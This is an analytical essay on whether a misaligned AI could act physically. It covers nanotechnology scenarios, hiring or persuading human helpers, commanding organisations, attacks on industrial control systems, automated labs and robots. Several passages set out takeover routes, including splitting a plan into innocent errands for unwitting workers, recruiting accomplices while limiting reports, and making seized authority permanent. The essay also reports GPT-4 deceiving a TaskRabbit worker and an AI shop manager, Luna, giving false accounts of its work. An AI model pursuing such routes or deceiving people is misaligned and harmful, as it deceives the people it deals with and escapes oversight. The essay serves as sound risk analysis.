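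- *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also starts from an elasticity of 1, between physical capital on one side and a mixture of labour and AI on the other, and then tests other values. In its baseline economy AI raises wages as long as this elasticity is above about 0.67, and lowers them below that.

None of these choices is a measurement of how well thinking replaces physical work. The elasticity of 0.6 that Kording and Marinescu borrow is just below the point where the wage result in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* changes. The two models divide the economy differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but small errors in an unmeasured elasticity can change a model's conclusions.

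The ceiling can also rise, because it is proportional to P. An economy with twice the machines and hands has a ceiling twice as high, and an AI could devote its surplus intelligence to building more machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that fundamental physical limits are too far away to block rapid growth this century, but distinguishes them from the limits of present engineering. Saturation therefore lasts until physical capacity catches up. US capital has been growing by about 3% a year, which suggests that catching up would take a long time unless machines start to build machines.

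An elasticity for the whole economy is a poor guide to what a misaligned AI could do, because the AI doesn't have to run a whole economy. It can choose projects that need little physical work, or that other people have already equipped. Whether it could cause a particular catastrophe depends on whether some route to it requires little enough physical work. The most famous proposed route of this kind uses nanotechnology.

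### Nanotechnology and the attempt to skip experiments

*AGI Ruin* describes a scenario in which an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It pays or persuades someone who doesn't know its plan to mix the proteins when they arrive. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds still smaller machines from a diamond-like material. These machines, which Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", copy themselves using sunlight and elements found in the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

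If this were possible, both halves of claim one would fail: 1c because there would be no long construction phase, and 1d because there would be nothing for anyone to notice. Yudkowsky presents the scenario as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI could do.

His reasons for thinking that an AI could skip most of the experiments come partly from games. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game within about a day. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and start a new game with almost no effort. Nobody can simulate a new kind of molecular machine that way, so the example shows how fast an AI can learn when experiments are easy to run, but not that experiments on such machines will be easy to run.

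His argument about how much evidence a very capable thinker needs is stronger. A single yes-or-no answer can rule out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. Someone who tests a million candidate designs one after another will need about half a million tests on average to find the right one. With perfectly chosen questions, 20 answers are enough, because halving a million candidates 20 times leaves only one. At one test a week, the search would take 20 weeks instead of nearly 10,000 years. Those 20 weeks of physical work remain even if, as this calculation assumes, the right design is among the candidates and every test gives a clear answer.

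Yudkowsky's scenario requires almost no failed attempts, because the proteins assemble into a working factory without any earlier batch having failed. He has not shown that an AI could do this. The limit on how much an AI can learn from each answer supports the claim that it could need few experiments, but not that it could need almost none. The difference matters because every order goes through a company and every mixture through a human assistant.

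*Contra EY* uses historical examples to dispute the same step. Very fast projects, such as the American P-80 jet fighter that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, relied on decades of earlier work. Technologies without such earlier work took much longer. The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build a working aeroplane, and another 23 passed before mass production. Vaccines based on mRNA took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis to mass manufacture, and LEDs needed at least 30 years before they were useful for lighting buildings. The post concludes that an AI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

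Readers of the post objected that such dates include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem. Submarines took 63 years to go from a proof of concept to sinking a warship, but for much of that time nobody was working hard on them. Other inventions had to wait for better materials, money, or permission. The dates therefore don't measure how long the necessary experiments would have taken if someone had run them one after another.

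In the serial-time formula, the time an AI needs depends heavily on how much of the work is physical. If a fifth of a 30-year development was physical work and the rest was thinking, an AI that thought a thousand times faster would need about 6 years. If nine tenths was physical, it would need about 27. *Contra EY* never establishes the physical share, so its 30-year figure is a reasonable warning against expecting instant results but a poor estimate of how long an AI would take.

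*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines the engineering more closely than any other critique. Titotal, a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale, looked at what happened when researchers tried to build with diamond-like material. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, aimed to build a desktop factory that would assemble products atom by atom. Even that factory would need a supply of simple gases, electric power and cooling. Yudkowsky's machines would have to find their own material and energy and still be small enough to travel in the bloodstream.

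The collaboration began with what sounds like the easiest task, which was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface with the tip of a tool, then remove the tip without pulling the atoms off. At this scale a tool holds its load by chemically bonding to it, which titotal compares to laying bricks with a hand glued to each brick. In one set of simulations, a tip containing germanium left the atoms behind in only one run out of five, and a tip containing silicon never did. A later paper claimed that the germanium tip worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

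An experiment could have settled the question, but the collaboration's only experimental team abandoned diamond after ten months because it was too hard to work with. As far as titotal could tell, only one group had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface, and without an image nobody can know whether the atoms stayed in place. The team had more success with silicon, using a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch. The diamond work stopped because of a practical measurement problem that no calculation about the tip would have revealed.

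Titotal guesses that nanotechnology of the kind Yudkowsky describes is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all, and expects experiments to remain a bottleneck even for a very advanced AI. People would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. Titotal's evidence is good support for the claim that the scenario leaves out a lot of hard physical work. It is weaker evidence about what a far better researcher could do, because it concerns a small, underfunded group that tried one approach. An AI might choose another material, or work with modified living cells, which already copy themselves. Titotal has not shown that all these routes need years of experiments, and accepts that it is very hard to prove a technology impossible when it breaks no law of physics.

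*grey goo is unlikely*, another critique, adds that a self-copying machine can't multiply faster than it can collect its scarcest material. For example, a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. The objection rules out designs that need large quantities of rare elements, but Yudkowsky specified a design made from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which are all in the air.

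### Cutting the number of trials

An AI could choose more informative experiments and use simulation to avoid building designs that would not work. This answers the critics better than the claim that it could do without experiments.

Much of the debate in the comments on *Contra EY* is about how well simulation can predict physical systems. One commenter pointed out that for many systems an exact calculation would take longer than anyone could wait, even with enormous computing power. Others replied that an AI wouldn't need exact answers and could avoid hard cases by choosing designs whose behaviour is easy to predict. For example, if the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5% with its surroundings, a machine can apply 10% more than the usual amount. A reader who simulates materials for a living agreed that exact calculations are impossibly slow, but said approximations work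 quite well for many purposes.

Nvidia reported an AI system for chip design that did a calculation in 3 seconds with 94% accuracy, where a conventional tool took 3 hours. An engineer can use it to try thousands of versions, then run the slow calculation on the best few before sending one to be manufactured. This reduces the number of physical trials, but the final one is still needed.

Small prediction errors still add up. Suppose that a new machine has 100 parts, that simulation predicts each part correctly 95% of the time, and that one wrong part stops the machine. The chance that it works the first time is about 0.6%. Testing the parts separately before assembly would reveal about five failures, and after redesigning those and testing again, perhaps none would remain. If the tests can run side by side, two or three rounds might be enough to get every part working. The first complete machine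 may then fail for a reason that appears only when the parts work together, requiring another round. So a very capable AI could more realistically hope to need a few rounds where human engineers need dozens than to succeed on the first try.

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the main example of prediction replacing laboratory work. Yudkowsky cites it against people who had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict these shapes. *Contra EY* replied that the version available at the time predicted only one stable shape for each protein and couldn't handle groups of proteins or attached metals. A reader compared this to assuming in the early days of GPT that it would never improve, and later versions of AlphaFold did remove some of these limits. But AlphaFold replaced new experiments by learning from a great many protein structures that laboratories had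 measured over decades. No such measurements exist for self-copying machines made of diamond-like material, since the researchers who tried couldn't confirm the placement of two atoms.

Those who expect fewer trials have therefore not shown how many fewer, and the number probably differs a lot between projects. A new version of a familiar technology can draw on plenty of data, so m could be large. For a technology that nobody has built, there are few measurements to check simulations against, so m could stay close to 1 until the AI collects more.

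Secrecy makes physical work harder to speed up. One reader of *Contra EY* expected an AI with willing human partners to be much faster than human researchers, but thought that having to hide might slow it down a lot. An AI working openly for a company can run hundreds of experiments at once and ask laboratory staff what went wrong. A hidden AI has to spread out its orders, lie about their purpose and limit what its helpers know, so it loses some of the advantages that make m large.

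The case for danger also doesn't depend on nanotechnology. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, assumes for the sake of argument that nanotechnology is impossible, that AI can't greatly improve itself, and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. The essay still concludes that an AI could be dangerous if it thinks roughly a hundred times faster than people, remembers everything and plans better. Such an AI would begin with hacking, bribery and impersonation, and would eventually need a way to give orders to people.

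## Acting through people

An AI without a body can still get physical work done by having people do it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent, a system that pursues a task through many steps on its own, gains a person's physical abilities by hiring that person. The agent can then have someone drive, carry items and hand them over. It doesn't have to wait for better robots, but whether it also avoids the slowness and unreliability in premise 1c depends on how well it can manage people who may be careless, suspicious or dishonest.

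### From an instruction to finished work

The AI has to get through six steps, and each can fail in its own way:

1. Obtain money or authority. The AI can earn money, steal it or receive it from the people who deploy it, but a bank may freeze the account and an owner may withdraw the permission to spend.
2. Recruit people. Those who answer may be incompetent, or may go straight to the police.
3. Instruct them. The AI knows the workplace only through descriptions and pictures, so it may leave out something that matters, and some of what the worker needs to know is tacit.
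4. Check the work. Software can check a mathematical proof, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes, but a worker can photograph the wrong building or report a delivery that never happened.
5. Correct mistakes. The AI has to notice the mistake in time, find the cause and explain the remedy to someone who may have stopped answering.
6. Keep people cooperating. Workers quit, ask for more money, compare notes or get frightened.

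Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, has publicly let its agents hire people. Its agent Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop. When a café run in a similar way needed a barista, the agent in charge advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The agents were able to recruit people, but Andon Labs had supplied the business, and it is the legal employer of the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. A misaligned AI acting in secret would not have a company supporting it in this way.

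The later steps went worse. Two customers couldn't pay because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the staff to accept payment. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, they emailed back and forth with Luna for about two weeks, and it sent contradictory instructions and payment links that didn't work. The mugs arrived broken. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, adds that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error.

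Luna was also slow to act on lateness, recommending one employee's dismissal only after they had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, according to HRKatha (2026), and the decision to dismiss was not entirely its own. Andon Labs thought a human manager would probably have acted sooner. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". The shop also lost a lot of money, according to another AI-generated summary, the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026).

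Luna had trouble instructing, checking and correcting its staff, even though they were willing, the business was legal and the owner wanted it to succeed. One shop is a small sample, though, and a better agent might run it well.

A controlled trial gives firmer evidence about instruction. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 people could also use leading mid-2025 language models without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus.

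Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Because so few people finished, the results are consistent with the models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues did find signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that using a language model increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the plausible range included no improvement. The models often recommended the wrong materials, so poor manual skill was not the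 only problem. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it is weaker evidence about an AI in charge of a project. The novices in the trial decided what to ask and when, whereas an AI in charge could demand a photograph after every step or hire someone with experience. But the novices also had a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to hide their work, advantages that people working for a misaligned AI might not have.

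### Paying people who don't know the purpose

An AI could divide a harmful plan into tasks that look innocent and hire a different stranger for each, none of whom would need to know the plan. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, the assistant who mixes the proteins is one of these unwitting helpers. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, during a safety test, got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight.

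RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software agents search for workers, post jobs and pay through a programming interface. The platform counted 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and by July it claimed 776,000 sign-ups, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its home page but doesn't say how many jobs have been completed.

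*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) is the nearest thing to a measurement. It covers all 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, which together offered places for 12,049 workers at a median of $25 each. Of the listings, 168 were still open, 50 had been cancelled, 39 had an assigned worker and 9 were partly filled. The other 37 were marked as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone filling a place.

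The paper's text describes 97.4% of the listings as filled or partly filled, but its status table contradicts this. The percentage is based on a figure of 295, which seems to be the number of filled places rather than listings. If so, workers had filled about 2.4% of the places on offer.

Even that is not a completion rate, because requesters can close a listing by hand. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters take the result and never pay. To see what the process is like for a worker, one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also describes earning nothing.

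The marketplace had no shortage of willing workers. Its 303 listings attracted 50,953 applications, more than four for every place. People will also do tasks without being told why. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason, and someone did it.

It is unclear how many of the employers are AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 listings to channels meant for software, although a person can use those channels too. Pérez Colomé reports a later count of 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled "human" and only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. These labels are poor evidence, because in February the site had labelled almost every listing "human", including all 99 from the software channels. But RentAHuman's founder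 says that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs.

The marketplace therefore shows that an AI could find someone to run an errand, and that the worker might never learn who was behind the request. It also attracted misuse from the start. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings for fake accounts and for impersonating someone in job interviews. A few simple screening rules would have caught 51 listings that they judged relevant to security, with one false alarm, but they expect a careful poster to get around such rules by rewording the request.

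Workers who don't know the purpose of a task, however, are less able to catch mistakes. A technician who knows what a part is for may notice that the supplier has sent the wrong one and suggest a substitute, while a stranger told only to move a box from one address to another will deliver the wrong box. The less an AI tells its helpers, the more it has to check itself, using the pictures and messages they send back.

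### Persuading people who do know

Helpers who understand the aim can solve problems without waiting for instructions. They are harder to recruit, because an AI has to convince them to do something most people would refuse to do and many would report.

Language models are already very good at changing people's minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

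The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it can produce information. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and as slow as the debaters', it no longer outperformed debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

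In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI's lead over professionals is striking, but keeping a conspirator loyal is a different task from raising 21 pence for a children's charity. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. About four and a half months after the donation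 experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give. An AI might sustain the effect by talking to its recruits repeatedly, but the experiments didn't test this.

An average effect may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a conspiracy needs only a few unusual people. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If one in a million of them would knowingly help a misaligned AI, the AI would have hundreds of potential accomplices.

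It would be hard for an AI to find willing accomplices without alerting everyone else. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree and one in 100 would report the approach. An AI that asked at random would cause about 100 reports for every recruit. It could do better by looking for people with a grievance or by starting with small favours, as human recruiters do, but that takes time, and the people who refused would still know about the approach. Neither rate is known, so the example shows only that the number of accomplices an AI could gain depends on more than its persuasive skill.

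### Holding authority over an organisation

Most people who follow instructions at work do so because the instructions come from their employer, not because they have been persuaded of the purpose or deceived about it. Software already gives such instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that in ride-hailing and logistics, software assigns tasks, decides their order and sets the metrics firms use to judge workers.

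Authority of this kind suits long projects much better than giving errands to strangers does. An organisation has premises, accounts, suppliers and people who know how the work is done. Its staff will correct many of an AI's mistakes without being asked, and few of them expect a reason for every order. But whoever grants the authority can withdraw it. Andon Labs can overrule Luna or switch it off, and a ride-hailing company can replace its software. To take over this way, an AI would have to make its authority permanent.

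The history of human rulers suggests that a misaligned AI wouldn't need a body to act in the physical world. A dictator's power has almost nothing to do with his physical strength, since other people make the arrests and fight the wars. Joseph Stalin, for example, rose through his office as General Secretary of the Communist Party and through years of making and breaking alliances.

However, Stalin ruled through a party. An officer obeys a ruler partly out of loyalty or for pay, and partly because he expects the other officers to obey and to punish him if he doesn't. Laws, customs and a shared history support that expectation. If an AI had openly seized command, each officer could expect the others to refuse. The AI would also find it hard to make credible promises of reward, because its followers would have little hold over it once its control was irreversible. People have followed human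 usurpers despite the same risk, though, and have often regretted it.

An AI might get around this by leaving the institution in place. It could act through a president or chief executive who always follows its advice, or use powers that people had lawfully given it. The officers would then be obeying the same office as before. But the president or chief executive may have second thoughts. Lawful powers depend on how much people choose to delegate, which is why Lee proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure.

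Adam Elkus raises a more general objection in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He argues that in many catastrophe scenarios people constantly meet obstacles while the machine meets none, even though it depends on people for every physical act. He uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the way the world resists plans, and thinks other people are the greatest source of it.

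Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with a small circle and relied on his secret services to find collaborators and predict the resistance. Informants told spies what they wanted to hear, spies told senior officers, and the result reached Putin, whom nobody dared to contradict. Elkus adds that Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares. An AI that hired helpers would also attract swindlers. Anthropic staff have already talked Claudius, an earlier AI shopkeeper that Andon Labs helped to set up, into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

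An AI would have some defences Putin lacked. It could read every report instead of a summary, compare accounts from people who don't know each other, and ask for video. But it would be even further removed from events than he was, and its helpers might use AI to fake the evidence.

Although Putin's plan failed, the war killed a great many people and he stayed in power. Friction makes it hard to get the result one wants, but it does much less to stop someone who already commands an army from causing large-scale harm. Elkus accepts that his objections don't decisively refute the scenarios. They are strongest against a plan that needs many accomplices to do exactly the right thing at the right moment, and weakest against an AI that has inherited a working chain of command and can make mistakes without failing.

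### Separate errands and long projects

Unreliable workers are a nuisance in one errand and a serious obstacle in a chain of them. Suppose a secret project needs 30 errands, each worker gets an errand right nine times out of ten, and one worker in a hundred tells somebody who stops the project. The AI can hire several people for each errand and use whichever result is good:

| Workers per errand | Every errand succeeds | Nobody gives the project away | Both |
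|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 74% | 3% |
| 2 | 74% | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 97% | 40% | 39% |

Hiring a second worker for each errand helps enormously, but a third increases the risk of exposure slightly more than it reduces the risk of failure. A company with nothing to hide would hire the third. If only one worker in a thousand gave the project away, hiring three per errand would bring the overall chance of success to 89%, so the result depends heavily on how much each worker can work out about the project. The example also assumes that workers fail independently and that the AI can tell a good result from a bad one, for which a photograph may not be enough.

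Today an AI can get people to do small, separate tasks, such as holding a sign, collecting a parcel or checking whether an office is open. Almost anyone can do them, and little is lost if an attempt fails. Premise 1c is wrong for tasks like these, since an AI with some money can cause a physical action within hours. Most agents ask even less of people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which an agent that gets stuck asks a person to approve something, supply a password or move an object, and then carries on.

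The evidence that an AI could run long, coordinated projects through people is much thinner. The clearest case is an AI-run shop that lost money even with a human company supporting it. Nothing in the trials or the marketplace data shows an AI directing dozens of people for months towards a result they would object to. How many people an AI would need to keep its own infrastructure running is an even larger question.

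Some of these limits could disappear quickly. Luna forgot its own rules, contradicted itself and went offline, but a software update can fix faults like those without new robots or factories. Better software would do less to stop an employee from wondering what the parcels are for and telling a friend.

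## Acting through connected equipment and robots

An AI that acts through machines needs cyber-physical systems, which are common in power stations, laboratories and vehicles, but it doesn't have to recruit people or keep them quiet. What an AI could do with such equipment depends on how the equipment works and what it was built to do.

### From a command to a movement

Software controls physical equipment through a feedback loop. A program sends a command, such as to close a valve halfway. A controller, usually a small dedicated computer, turns the command into electrical signals, and an actuator, such as a motor or a pump, turns the signals into movement. A sensor measures the result. The controller compares the measurement with the command, corrects any difference and repeats the cycle.

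Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes what can happen without the sensor and the correction. Two teams of the company's staff were programming four-legged robots, and one team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, but the robot carried out the command as given, and the organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

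Corrections also have to come quickly. Suppose a robot's hand is 10 centimetres from a cup, and each pass through the loop removes half of the remaining error. After five passes the hand is about 3 millimetres away. At a hundred passes a second, those five passes take a twentieth of a second. If a large language model took three seconds to decide on each correction, they would take fifteen seconds, and someone might have moved the cup by then.

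Robot makers tend to divide the work between two AI models. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model plans the task and a second model works out the gripper positions and joint angles. The planner can be slow as long as the second model is fast.

The sensors limit how well the loop works. In Anthropic's experiment, one team trained its robot to recognise a green ball, but the method stopped working when someone put the ball on green artificial grass.

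Even the best software can only move a machine in the ways its actuators allow. Someone who takes over a water pump can change the flow of water, but can't make the pump open a door or drive to another site. An AI whose plan needs ten different physical actions has to find ten kinds of specialised equipment in the right places, or one machine general enough to do all ten. Most networked equipment today is specialised, which limits what a hijacker can do with it as much as it limits the owner.

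### Attacks on industrial equipment

Skilled human teams have already used software to attack industrial equipment. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Attackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again a year later.

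| Attack | Preparation | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About four years, judging by traces of early versions | Roughly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months inside the companies' networks | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Months | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity supply | Just over an hour |

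These attacks fit premise 1c fairly well, since they took experts months or years and caused damage that the victims could repair. In 2015 Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and operated the switches by hand, which might not have been possible on a more automated grid. The industrial security firm Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers had also tried and failed to cause lasting physical damage.

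But the attackers may not have been trying to do as much damage as possible. Stuxnet's makers wanted it to stay hidden, and a government that attacks a power grid has to consider retaliation. An AI that didn't care about secrecy or retaliation might attack many targets at once, so the recovery times in the table are poor evidence about the worst case.

AI could also shorten the preparation. AI systems have improved quickly in simulated cyberattacks, and the best can now complete long ones without human help. But some of the preparation is physical. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges like Iran's, which somebody first had to obtain and install. An AI without a copy of its target would have to rely on a simulation or experiment on the real equipment, where operators might notice.

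All three attacks broke something, which is much easier than running it productively. Suppose a plant works only while 50 conditions hold, such as the right temperature, pressure and supply of materials. An attacker can stop the plant by upsetting any one of them, but needs all 50 to get its product. If each condition holds on 99% of days without human attention, all 50 hold on only about 60% of days.

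The plant's staff now deal with the other 40%, but after a hijacking they would be trying to shut the AI out. Hijacked equipment is therefore much more useful for causing an outage or a collapse of services than for keeping control afterwards. To keep a plant running, an AI would need either the staff's cooperation or machines that can do their work.

### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories are a better test of whether AI can run equipment productively, because the owner wants the AI to succeed. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a Boston laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells, and used a glowing green protein as the test product.

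GPT-5 proposed batches of mixtures, and a program checked that the laboratory could make them. Robots then combined the ingredients, kept them warm, usually for about 20 hours, and measured how much protein each mixture had produced. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch. In six months the laboratory ran this cycle six times and tested 29,527 different mixtures, or about 36,000 including the rest of the project. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and its yield was 27% higher.

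People still had a lot to do. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures the machines followed, and prepared and loaded the ingredients. When identical mixtures gave very different results in the first round, staff changed the stock solutions and tested them by hand. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work still needs experienced operators, and that the result covers one protein and one production system.

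It is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model received internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe, but staff had also just improved the DNA and cell extract used in every mixture. The 40% saving is relative to that earlier recipe, not to results from human scientists using the same robots.

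Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates, each holding hundreds of tiny reactions, had fundamental design flaws. For one, the model tried to override a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients. For the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every mixture, and so no protein. A ruined plate costs little to replace, but a unit error in a chemical plant could be far more serious.

The laboratory also shows the limits of specialised equipment. GPT-5 could choose from an enormous number of mixtures, but the system was designed so that it couldn't write a new procedure or use the robots for anything else.

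Later work with Anthropic's models improved the design and analysis more than the physical work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 target molecules and succeeded against 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. A laboratory has to test about eight designs for each one that works at a success rate of 12%, but only about three at 30%, so better design reduces the number of physical trials here by a factor of two or three.

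People outside Anthropic still had to arrange those trials. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Anthropic worked with two other companies to test the designs in the laboratory. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic couldn't confirm that any of 90 designs attached to one of the more difficult targets, an unusually smooth protein. In a second test, Claude Opus 5 processed the raw files from a contract laboratory's instruments in about 20 minutes, but the laboratory had already taken the measurements.

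An automated laboratory can also misidentify what it has made. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had worked as intended, but the automatic analysis of their results was unreliable. An AI that depends on such an analysis could work from wrong results for weeks.

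### Robots under the direction of language models

Mobile robots are less specialised than laboratory machines, and AI systems have recently become much better at operating some of them. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and let only one team use Claude. Both teams had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller and then with their own software.

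The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Sources recommended different ways to connect, some online advice was wrong, and the team without Claude rejected the easiest method before the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

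Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, couldn't do the tasks without people. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated part of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials.

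This is a large improvement in one of the slow steps between software and the physical world. An AI that can quickly work out how to operate unfamiliar machines can use many more of them. Standard connections could make this step easier still. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a common software layer, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026, that could let AI agents discover and operate many kinds of programmable device.

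Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The human volunteers had managed this with the handheld controller after some practice. They could see the ball drift, connect that to their last move and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the task was possible with this robot. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

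The human comparison is limited too, because the volunteers were beginners and each condition had only one team. The robot came with software that kept it balanced and moved its legs, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI could develop that kind of control.

In a test by Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shop, Sharrock and colleagues gave language models control of a small wheeled robot. It had no arms, but it could map its surroundings, avoid obstacles and drive to a chosen point. The models had to find a delivery near the entrance, work out which bag probably contained butter, take butter to someone and wait until they had picked it up.

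The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks. Three people who steered the same robot through a web interface averaged 95%, although they had not seen the building or the tasks before. When the person they were looking for had moved, the models never asked where that person was. They also rarely waited for confirmation of the pickup. Grok 4, for example, drove back to its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived.

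Some failures were physical as well as social. One model, trying to warn people about a staircase, drove its robot closer to photograph it, and the robot went over the edge. Extra training for robotics didn't obviously help, since a version of Gemini specialised in physical reasoning scored 27%.

Sharrock and colleagues' scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The team ran each task only five times per model, so one lucky run raises a task score by 20 percentage points. The models also date from 2025, and Project Fetch shows how much can change in ten months. The human result is more informative, because it shows that even this cheap robot could do nearly everything the test required when a competent person steered it.

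*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, which covers research up to the end of August 2026, concludes that robots and automated laboratories have shown what is feasible under limited conditions, but finds no comparable evidence that they work reliably unsupervised in open environments.

### Whether hands or software are the main limit

Roboticists disagree about what holds robots back in manual tasks such as plugging in a cable or replacing a small part. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argued in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. They train their robots largely on videos of people doing tasks, which show where fingers go but not how hard they press or whether an object has begun to slip.

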